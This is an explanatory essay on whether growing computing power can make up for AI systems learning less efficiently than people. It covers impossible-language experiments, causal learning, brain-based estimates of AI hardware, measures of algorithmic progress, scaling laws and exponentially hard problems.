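- **Shuffled languages** change the order of the tokens. Some do so at random, some use a fixed new order for each sentence length, and some shuffle only within small groups of neighbouring tokens.
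- **Reversed languages** put all or part of each sentence backwards.
- **Counting languages** remove the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural and put a marker four words or tokens later.

They measured learning by perplexity, which converts the loss into a number of options. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The models learned ordinary English best. They did worst on random shuffles, then on the fixed orders for each sentence length, and then on the local shuffles, which were easier when the shuffled groups were smaller. Their results on the reversed and counting languages were much closer to their results on English. A more detailed test of the counting languages showed that the models could learn to place the marker correctly, but predicted it less confidently than when it came right after the verb. Kallini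 and colleagues suggest that the models are biased toward language in which words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

All of this was based on English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on matching translations in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower perplexity than all of its altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping every pair of neighbouring words made no significant difference. However, perplexity did not cleanly separate real from impossible languages as groups. English shuffled in groups of three was easier for the models than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

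Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached the opposite conclusion with much the same method. They compared each of nine languages with six altered versions, making 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of them, about what chance would give. In English and Italian, fully reversed sentences were slightly easier than normal ones. The researchers prepared the text differently and used different training settings, which they acknowledge could have affected the results. They add that if small technical choices can reverse the finding, it is poor evidence that the models share human preferences. This is a fair objection to using these experiments to explain why human languages look as they do.

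The results of a smaller experiment also depended on the training data. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2, when trained on a small dataset, had about half as much loss on natural language as on two impossible languages. With a larger dataset, one of the impossible rules made almost no difference to the loss. Each result came from a single training run.

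### What the results say about people and larger models

The dispute is partly about which languages are informative tests. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald cited several of these experiments in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) as evidence that language models have biases suited to human language. Bowers and Mitchell object that the hardest languages in the experiments are either random, with no word order to learn, or require a separate word order for every sentence length. Any learner would struggle with these. In their view, the informative tests are languages with a simple rule unlike those of human languages, and models often learn these almost as easily as English.

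Futrell and Mahowald, who took part in the 2024 study, reply that every altered language was harder to learn than English. Both descriptions are accurate, because English was always easier but sometimes only slightly. They also point out that a preference can help a learner without making any language impossible to learn, and they question whether people meet the standard the critics set for machines. In a 2003 experiment, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language.

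Other evidence about people suggests the opposite. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes a study in which researchers taught Berber and an invented language, Epun, to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Neither he nor the comparison groups could learn the rules in Epun that ignored sentence structure. Some brain-imaging studies have found that people use different brain regions for possible and impossible languages. Better evidence will be hard to get because, as Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, adult volunteers already know a language, which affects how they learn another, and raising children on an impossible one would be deeply unethical.

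The experiments above used small models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered languages than on the matching version of English.

| Change to English | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in random order | 84% | 92% | 39% |
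| A fixed new order for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words later | 33% | 13% | 1% |

For languages with a consistent rule, the larger models nearly closed some of the gaps. This fits what Chomsky said about such systems better than the GPT-2 results do. But the larger models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered English. They may have learned to decode it, which is easier than learning it as a first language. Size also seems to explain only part of the change. Among the Qwen models, going from half a billion to 14 billion parameters reduced the gap for partly reversed sentences from 5.5% to 2.9%.

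Together, the experiments show that "equal facility" is too strong a claim for small models and scrambled languages, but close to the truth for some languages with simple rules unlike those of human languages. This is reasonable evidence that the models learn differently from people, but weak evidence that they cannot match people, since being able to learn backwards English does not stop a model from learning English. *Language Re-generation* (2026) makes a similar point, that a language may be impossible for people to acquire and still be a well-defined problem that a neural network can solve.

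### Can a system that learns from data learn causes?

Chomsky and colleagues made a testable prediction that a machine-learning program may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with sentences like "John ate". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, tried the sentence and reported within days, in his reply *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, that ChatGPT seemed to interpret it correctly from context. Piantadosi also notes that the models of the time could handle several examples from the Chomsky essay, including reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

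Aaronson also answers the charge that the models could learn that the earth is flat. He says that a system trained on false information will learn false things. So will people, who for centuries learned from their teachers that the sun goes round the earth. In reply to the essay's complaint that ChatGPT avoids taking moral positions, he points out that OpenAI trained it to do so because it is a consumer product.

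Correct answers to a few examples do not refute Pearl's mathematics. A learner that only observes cannot, in general, tell whether the drug works or the patients who took it were healthier to begin with. But this limit applies to observational data, and language models also train on other kinds. A medical article may report the result of a trial in which researchers randomly chose who took a drug, so a model trained on the article gets the result of an intervention without intervening itself. Text also contains explanations people have worked out, including how calendars work, so a model trained on it need not predict that every year will begin with "19". Pearl accepted much of this in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, where he said that language models can draw on the causal knowledge of the people who wrote their training text.

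AI systems can also intervene for themselves. A coding agent that changes one line of a program and reruns the tests is doing an experiment, and training that rewards success encourages it to choose useful ones. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2023 that even imitation can teach this skill. They trained a network to copy an expert who experimented to find out which variables affected which others. Afterwards, the network could experiment in the same way to find and use causal links that had never appeared in its training.

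The fourth step therefore fails against today's systems, because they read reports of experiments and can run their own. It would hold for a machine that only observed. Deutsch's objection is harder to answer, because a machine could learn every explanation people have written down and still be unable to think of a new one.

Piantadosi argues that fitting a model to data can already be a way of choosing between theories. He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, *r*, or with distance squared. The physicist could write a formula that includes both possibilities:

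*F* = *α* × 1/*r* + (1 − *α*) × 1/*r*²

Measurements of the force support the first theory if they fit best when *α* is close to 1, and the second if they fit best when *α* is close to 0. Adjusting *α* is therefore a way to compare the two theories. A neural network can represent a vast range of formulas, so training it amounts to searching among a vast range of theories.

Deutsch could reply that the physicist had thought of both theories before the fitting began. A neural network does not need such a short list, but many different formulas can fit the same measurements almost equally well and disagree about distances at which nobody has measured. The best fit may therefore predict accurately within the range of the data and still not be the correct law. The example does not settle whether large systems do find laws and new explanations, which is a question for experiments.

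### Whether a different method rules out the same results

Showing that the mind works differently from a computer does not show that computing power cannot achieve the same results in another way, though people who make this argument often assume it does. Deep Blue chose its moves very differently from Kasparov and still won their 1997 match.

Some of the essay's standards apply to a machine's method rather than its results. Chomsky and colleagues call prediction without explanation "pseudoscience" even when it succeeds. A scientist who wants to understand gravity may agree, but someone who needs to know where a hurricane will strike can still use an unexplained prediction. Similarly, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, computing power cannot replace efficiency, whatever the machine achieves.

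The best-known defenders of human explanation also do not claim that machines must remain inferior. Chomsky and colleagues write that the moment when mechanical minds surpass human brains "may come", but deny that it can come while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. Deutsch goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think about anything a person can, must be possible on an ordinary computer. The brain is a physical object, he reasons, and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process as closely as one likes. He thinks the field still lacks a program that can create explanations, and that nobody will be able to write one without first understanding how people do it. If Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power are roughly right, the hardware for such a program already exists.

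But Deutsch's own account suggests another way to create knowledge. He holds that biological evolution also creates knowledge, such as how to build an eye, through random variation and selection, without understanding anything. This took hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of failures. A machine that generates millions of candidate proofs or designs and discards the ones that fail works in a similar way, only much faster. Deutsch adds that knowledge from evolution has limited reach, because genes that build a working wing contain no theory of flight that would help to design a rocket. The machine also needs a way to detect failures. A computer program can check a mathematical proof, but to test a new theory of a disease, someone must first work out what the theory predicts and which experiment could prove it wrong.

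## The case that a better learning algorithm will decide the matter

Other researchers agree that people learn much more efficiently than today's models and doubt that larger machines alone will make up the difference. But they think this efficiency comes from an algorithm that a computer could run as well as a brain can. A machine running it would have both the efficiency and the computing power.

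Albert Gu designs model architectures at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Cartesia AI. In *More learning, less data*, he argues that because people need so much less data than models do, there must be a learning algorithm, training objective or architecture that gets more out of each example. He thinks it would form better abstractions and filter out noise, work that developers now do for their models by selecting and cleaning the data.

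The human example proves that an efficient learner is possible, but it does not show how hard the algorithm is to find or how much computing power it needs.

### Byrnes's estimate of one gaming graphics card

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that human-level AI will need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training. He does not think language models will reach human level at any size.

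Byrnes's main evidence is the brain's design. He regards the cortex, with its 100 million similar repeating units, as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The instructions for the whole brain must fit in a genome of only about 750 megabytes, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design let humans invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. He also thinks the brain does more than imitate, since deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language when they had none around them.

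The hardware figure comes from Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which applies Carlsmith's mechanistic method with values from the low end of his ranges. Byrnes assumes 0.1 to 1 signals a second per synapse and one operation per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He suspects that even this is far too high, because a program can use the brain's method without imitating its neurons. He compares this to emulating old game consoles. In 2011 a programmer struggled to get an exact emulator of the 1990 Super Nintendo to run at full speed on a PC with a clock about a thousand times faster, but rougher emulators had played the same games on 1990s PCs.

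Byrnes treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card manages 8.3×10¹³.

Byrnes also expects training to take little compute. By age 20, an engineer's brain has done about twenty times as much computation as it does in one year of work. He cites an estimate that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. He puts the training compute for human-level AI at a thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2×10²² FLOP. One gaming card would need more than seven years to do this, but ten H100 chips at full speed could do it in under two weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to use about that many chips.

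Memory is a weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. He later raised the limit to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes has kept his conclusion even though a gaming card cannot hold 100 gigabytes. He thinks that if he is badly wrong, it will most likely be because researchers miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with brute force.

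In a reply to the 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he expects the first versions of any new method to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. Someone with a large data centre would then get valuable results more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card. He also thinks developers would combine the new method with language models, making progress more gradual.

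If Greenblatt is right, computing power will still determine who benefits first from a better algorithm. It would also matter afterwards. Byrnes himself expects developers to surpass human level by adding neurons, speed and copies. If each human-level system needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Colossus 2 has enough raw computing power to run about 22 million of them.

### Marblestone on the brain's reward signals

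Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain is trained to do. A language model's first stage of training has one simple objective, predicting the next token. In a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone suggested that much of what evolution built into the brain is reward signals, which vary between parts of the brain and stages of childhood. These signals would direct a child's learning towards what is useful at each age.

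He draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning part, mainly the cortex, and a steering part that includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. For example, an inborn circuit in the steering part may make a child flinch at a small scuttling shape. The cortex learns to predict the flinch, and eventually even the words "there's a spider on your back", which no gene could contain, make the child react.

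This would explain how a small genome can guide so much learning. It would also mean that copying the cortex's algorithm is not enough, because developers would need suitable reward signals, and neuroscientists do not have a full list of the ones the brain uses.

### Branwen's proposal for oversized networks

Gwern Branwen, who wrote the essay on the scaling hypothesis, doubts that the brain has a special learning rule. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he notes that no biologically plausible rule proposed so far has clearly beaten backpropagation, and that the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. He suggests that people learn efficiently because their brains are enormous relative to the data they learn from. Larger networks learn more from each example, but developers usually choose smaller ones because these can process more text on the same budget.

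His proposal has three parts:

- The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion.
- The training text would be only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible and to leave little that is worth memorising.
- The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. The high phases would knock the network out of solutions based on memorised cases, and the low phases would let it settle into better ones.

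The idea builds on an effect called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic problems first memorises the answers and fails on new problems. If training continues long enough, it sometimes finds a general method and starts solving new problems. Branwen hopes his recipe would cause this across many skills at once. The network would remember little of what it had read and would perform badly for much of its training, which he thinks resembles human childhood.

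The compute required is not extreme. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on a single pass through 100 million words would take about 8×10²² FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the compute used to train Kimi K2. Many passes would require proportionally more.

Branwen suggests testing the idea on arithmetic first. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, train small models with many learning-rate schedules, and see whether any schedule improved performance on those problems faster with more training. A catapulted model could be worse on average and still pass this test. Researchers could then look inside the model to check that it had learned a real method of arithmetic. In a second test, they would see whether small image classifiers trained this way resist the subtly altered pictures that fool ordinary ones. Branwen rates his proposal "unlikely".

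### How much of past progress came from new algorithms

An analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period to find out where this gain came from.

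The study measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. Most of the inventions tested had a gain of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with scale, because the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as modern transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

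Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the gains multiply.

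This finding weakens a common argument for brute force. A developer who uses ten times the compute to make up for a tenfold disadvantage assumes the disadvantage will stay tenfold. It would have kept growing for someone still using LSTMs. Nobody has measured whether the brain's algorithm also improves faster with scale than a transformer does, but if it does, larger machines will not close the gap as easily as its present size suggests.

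The large figures are less certain than the experimental results they are extrapolated from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the extrapolation reaches 10²³, more than a million times as much.

### Estimates of the current pace

Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving vary widely, partly because they count different things. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) counts only changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture and the rule for adjusting parameters. Epoch AI also counts better data and anything else besides compute that improves training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

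| Estimate | What it counts | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself | Probably under 10 times in total, or about 30% a year |
| Epoch AI | All improvements in training, including data | About 10 times a year (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached | About 20 times a year (range 2 to 200) |

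The importance of algorithms also depends on whether one looks at the best models or the cheapest. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold among those models. Algorithmic progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the same period.

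Efficiency mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50. So in those years developers reached new levels of performance mainly through computing power, while better methods reduced the compute needed to reach existing levels.

### Whether the gains are in compute or in data

All these figures measure compute efficiency. They do not measure how much less data a model needs, and learning from little data is people's clearest advantage.

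Training compute depends on both parameters and tokens, so if a better method shrinks both equally, a hundredfold reduction in compute is only a tenfold reduction in data. On that assumption, the total gain of 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 58, far less than the learning gap for language.

Some gains in compute efficiency even increase the need for data. For example, researchers at OpenAI advised developers in 2020 to spend extra compute mainly on larger models, but researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that it was better to increase model size and data in equal proportion. Developers who followed the new advice could reach the same loss with less compute by training smaller models on more text.

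Better data also accounts for some of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge says he thinks it accounts for a large part, although he relies mainly on his experience and not on detailed measurements. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Byrnes points out that a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to this 600-fold saving, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8.

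Better data can help a model learn more from each token without making it a better learner, just as a clear textbook helps a student without improving the student's memory. People or other models have to produce and select that data. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the teacher first.

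### AI systems that look for better algorithms

AI systems may find a more efficient algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts that language models will do this on their own, but expects them to be useful research tools. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a small trial of the idea in May 2026, described in its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

The trial used a public contest in which contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters to a given loss in as few steps as possible. The rules fix the model and the data, and let contestants change only the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters, and a few related settings.

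Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, worked on the problem for about two weeks. Their roughly 10,000 training runs took about 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

Each step uses the same amount of text, so this improves data efficiency as well as compute efficiency, but only by 2%. Closing a thousandfold gap would take about 340 successive improvements of that size, and optimisers may not have room for that many.

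The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they depended on other people's ideas. One important component of Claude Code's record came from a public submission that it found only after the researchers restarted it. In one round, the researchers required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The researchers also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Prime Intellect calls the trial a lower bound on what agents could do, and developers have since released stronger models than the two tested.

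If agents do learn to make larger discoveries, the better algorithms they find could produce better AI researchers, which would speed up further discovery. Epoch AI considers this plausible but uncertain, and notes that a shortage of compute could slow it. Agents can test thousands of ideas cheaply on small models, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller at that scale than it later became. An agent that judges ideas only by small experiments could overlook a method whose main benefits appear in large training runs, which are too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

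## When more power makes up for inefficiency and when it cannot

Supporters of brute force often assume that a disadvantage in efficiency stops mattering once a machine is powerful enough. Whether it does depends on how the disadvantage changes as computing power grows. A scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, makes the possibilities easier to compare:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵃ

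*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. *A* sets how far above the floor the learner is at a given amount of compute, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. The formula assumes that developers can find more data as compute grows.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) notes that improving a model by a constant factor takes orders of magnitude more scale. Under this formula, halving the distance to the floor takes about 100 times as much compute if *a* is 0.15, about the value implied by DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law for language models. It takes about 1,000 times as much if *a* is 0.10, and about a million times as much if *a* is 0.05.

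### A constant disadvantage

Suppose two learners have the same floor and an exponent of 0.15, but *A* is twice as large for the less efficient one. At every scale, that learner needs about 100 times as much compute (2 to the power of 1/0.15) to reach the same loss. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for leading training runs, the less efficient learner stays just under three years behind.

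However, the difference in loss shrinks as both learners get more compute. If their losses start 0.4 and 0.8 above the floor, a millionfold increase in compute for both brings them to about 0.05 and 0.10 above it, cutting the difference about eightfold.

A smaller difference in loss means a smaller difference in ability on some tasks but not on others. Suppose that each learner's error rate is proportional to how far its loss is above the floor, and that the better learner initially gets 1% of steps wrong and the worse one 2%. On a task with 100 steps that allows no errors, they succeed 37% and 13% of the time. After the millionfold increase, they succeed 88% and 78% of the time. But on a task with 1,000 steps, they succeed only 28% and 8% of the time. More computing power makes the worse learner's disadvantage less important on the original task, but the disadvantage matters again on longer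 ones.

Evidence suggests that many improvements work like this. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that better architectures and optimisers lowered the loss at every scale without changing the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer example, the optimiser Muon, which makes training about 40% more compute-efficient than the usual optimiser does across a range of scales.

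### A disadvantage that grows with scale

Now suppose that two learners start with the same compute and the same loss, and have the same floor, but their exponents are 0.15 and 0.10. A millionfold increase in compute reduces the better learner's distance from the floor to about an eighth of what it was. The other learner needs a billionfold increase to get there, or 1,000 times as much compute as the better one, because a million to the power of 0.15 equals a billion to the power of 0.10. If the better learner's compute grows a billionfold, the other needs about 30,000 times as much to match it.

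The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is one real example. Chen and colleagues found smaller ones among changes to the transformer itself. Their most effective method starts training with fewer layers, then copies the middle layers partway through to make the network deeper. A standard transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP used 1.30 times as much compute as this method needed to reach the same loss. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it used 1.55 times as much.

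On a second collection of text, Chen and colleagues project that this advantage will grow from 1.6 times at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.7 times at 10²⁵. They tested the prediction with a run about eight times larger than any used to fit the curve, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. A 100,000-fold increase in compute raises the advantage by only about 70%. With exponents of 0.10 and 0.15, the same increase would raise it more than 300-fold.

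Exponents are also hard to measure. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their new designs with settings tuned for the standard transformer, its better exponent disappeared. They also assumed that every design had the same floor, so some of the apparent difference in exponents could be a difference in floors.

Knowledge that developers build into a network can change the exponent too. When a molecule rotates, the forces between its atoms rotate with it. A network can have this symmetry built in or learn it from examples. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that networks with the symmetry built in had better exponents, so their advantage grew with compute. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared symmetric and ordinary networks at predicting how solid objects interact. An ordinary network could become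 as data-efficient as a symmetric one if it trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples, such as rotated ones. But the symmetric network was still better at every compute budget tested.

In image recognition, by contrast, scale removed the advantage of convolution, perhaps because convolution's assumptions about pictures, unlike a physical symmetry, are only roughly true. It isn't clear whether infants' expectations about objects and people are more like those assumptions or more like a physical symmetry.

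*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale, as Banko and Brill had found with much simpler programs. If the architectures differed only in *A*, their curves would never cross, and the same one would be best at every scale.

### Limits that more compute does not remove

A learner whose error floor is 0.1 higher than another's can never catch up once the other is within 0.1 of its own floor.

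The lowest error a learner can reach may be higher because the learner lacks information. This is why more text could not correct some errors in Banko and Brill's experiment, and why the patient records could not show whether a drug worked.

A learner may also have all the information it needs but be unable to work out what it implies. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short secret key into a long stream of digits that look random. Anyone who knows the key can predict every digit. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a blog post about a mathematical result, explains why an efficient learner without the key can do no better than guess. If it does at least as well as guessing, its predictions must be almost the same as guessing, so its loss on a stream of ones and zeros stays at about 0.69 per digit, compared with zero for someone with the key. With unlimited compute,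 a learner could overcome this limit by trying every key, but the number of possible keys doubles with each binary digit added to the key.

Training by trial and reward can have a limit of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the share of problems that a language model solves with an S-shaped curve:

share solved = *r*₀ + (*R* − *r*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

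The model starts at *r*₀ and approaches a ceiling, *R*. *C*ₘ is the compute at which it has made half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model started at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and a *B* of 1, it would solve 40% of the problems at *C*ₘ, 56% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. Another millionfold increase would add less than half a percentage point.

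But this ceiling applies only to one model and one training method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers these experiments, reports that a larger model outperformed one with 8 billion parameters while using a sixth of the compute for this stage of training. Using more compute in a different part of the system may therefore help after the gains from one kind of training have levelled off.

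### Whether the rival is also growing

A person's brain does not get faster when computer chips do. Even a machine with a larger *A* or a smaller exponent will eventually match a person whose performance stays the same, as long as its compute and data keep growing and its floor is low enough. Supporters of brute force are right about this comparison. But if people owe their advantage to an algorithm that computers could also run, as Byrnes and Gu think, the machine may have to match another machine that runs that algorithm with growing compute of its own.

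| Disadvantage | Extra compute needed to match the better learner at the start | Extra compute needed after the better learner's compute grows a millionfold | Result against a rival that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is twice as large | 100 times | 100 times | Catches up |
| Exponent is 0.10, not 0.15 | None | 1,000 times | Overtakes it, but more slowly |
| Floor is higher | Depends on the starting point | May be impossible | Catches up only if the rival's loss is above this floor |

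Nobody knows which row describes the human advantage. Researchers can train a family of models with different amounts of compute and fit a curve to the results, but they cannot scale up a human brain a millionfold to fit a comparable curve for people.

### Problems that grow exponentially

For some problems, each small increase in size multiplies the work. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4×10³⁸ possible values. If Colossus 2 could test one key per operation, which is generous, it would need about 5 billion years to try them all. A machine a billion times more powerful would need about five years. But adding 30 bits to the key would bring the time back to about 5 billion years, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

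Games are similar. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so searching one half-move (one move by one player) further ahead takes about 35 times as much work. The number of extra half-moves a faster machine can search is the logarithm of the increase in power divided by the logarithm of the number of legal moves per position. Go has about 250 moves per position, so the same increase in power adds fewer half-moves.

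Programs can reduce the work without missing anything important. If one reply shows that a move is bad, the program does not need to examine the other replies. In the ideal case, where the program always looks at the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the full number of positions and can search twice as deep for the same amount of work.

| Increase in computing power | Chess, full search | Chess, ideal pruning | Go, full search | Go, ideal pruning |
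|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million times | 3.9 half-moves | 7.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| A billion times | 5.8 half-moves | 11.7 | 3.8 | 7.5 |

The British mathematician James Lighthill called this kind of growth the "combinatorial explosion". In a 1973 report for Britain's science funding body, he blamed it for much of AI's disappointing progress. He thought researchers had succeeded on small problems with methods that could not work on large ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that good chess players first notice which part of the position matters and only then calculate. He doubted that programmers could capture this ability in rules for narrowing the search.

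Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that predictions about superintelligence rely on an undefined idea of intelligence, and that the difficulty of computational problems is a better guide to what AI can do. That difficulty is a good reason to doubt that a very intelligent machine could solve every problem. But it does not show that people will keep an advantage over machines, because people face the same hard problems with less computing power.

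Looking a few half-moves further ahead can also improve play a lot. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared computing power with performance in five fields. Ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with a lead of that size can expect to take about 80% of the points in a match. Six tenfold increases, or a millionfold in total, would add about 1,450 points in chess if the trend continued, enough to win almost every game.

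The same pattern appears outside games. In American weather forecasting, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the average error of temperature forecasts three days ahead. That error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady improvement in such fields requires exponential growth in computing power. They warn that this growth will become too expensive if computing power stops getting cheaper.

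These figures probably overstate the effect of computing power alone, because newer programs usually have better software too. But the team that built Deep Blue expected a similar gain when planning its hardware, about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed.

### How learned judgement reduces the search

Programs could learn the judgement that Dreyfus described, so programmers never had to write it as rules. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It therefore did not have to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game.

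Suppose a network narrows Go's 250 possible moves to the five most promising at each turn. A millionfold increase in computing power then lets a full search of those moves go 8.6 half-moves deeper, compared with 2.5 if it considered all 250. The work still grows exponentially with depth, but much more slowly. However, the network may discard the winning move.

Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. In Go, that increase alone would extend a full search by only 1.6 half-moves, or 3.2 with ideal pruning. Computing power was still essential for the training that produced AlphaGo's judgement. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go.

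Better judgement can also replace a lot of computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, several years before Deep Blue beat him.

Protein folding shows that the number of possibilities can be a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and a medium-sized one might have 10³⁰⁰ possible arrangements, too many for any computer to try. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately because it learned from known proteins which arrangements are likely.

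This works only if the problem has patterns that a machine can learn. Encryption designers try to ensure that a nearly correct key gives no clue to the correct one. The exponential objection is strongest for such problems, but human insight does not help much with them either.

### What unlimited computing power would allow

Two mathematical results describe what a general method could do if computing power were no obstacle. One is a method of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff began working on in the 1960s. It starts with every possible computer program and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards programs whose output disagrees with the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

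If the data involve no chance, this method learns quickly. Each time it predicts a bit wrongly, it discards the programs that made the same prediction, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program always keeps its weight, which is 2⁻ᴷ if the program is *K* bits long. The total weight can therefore never fall below 2⁻ᴷ, so the method can make at most *K* mistakes, or 1,000 for a 1,000-bit program, however long the data continue.

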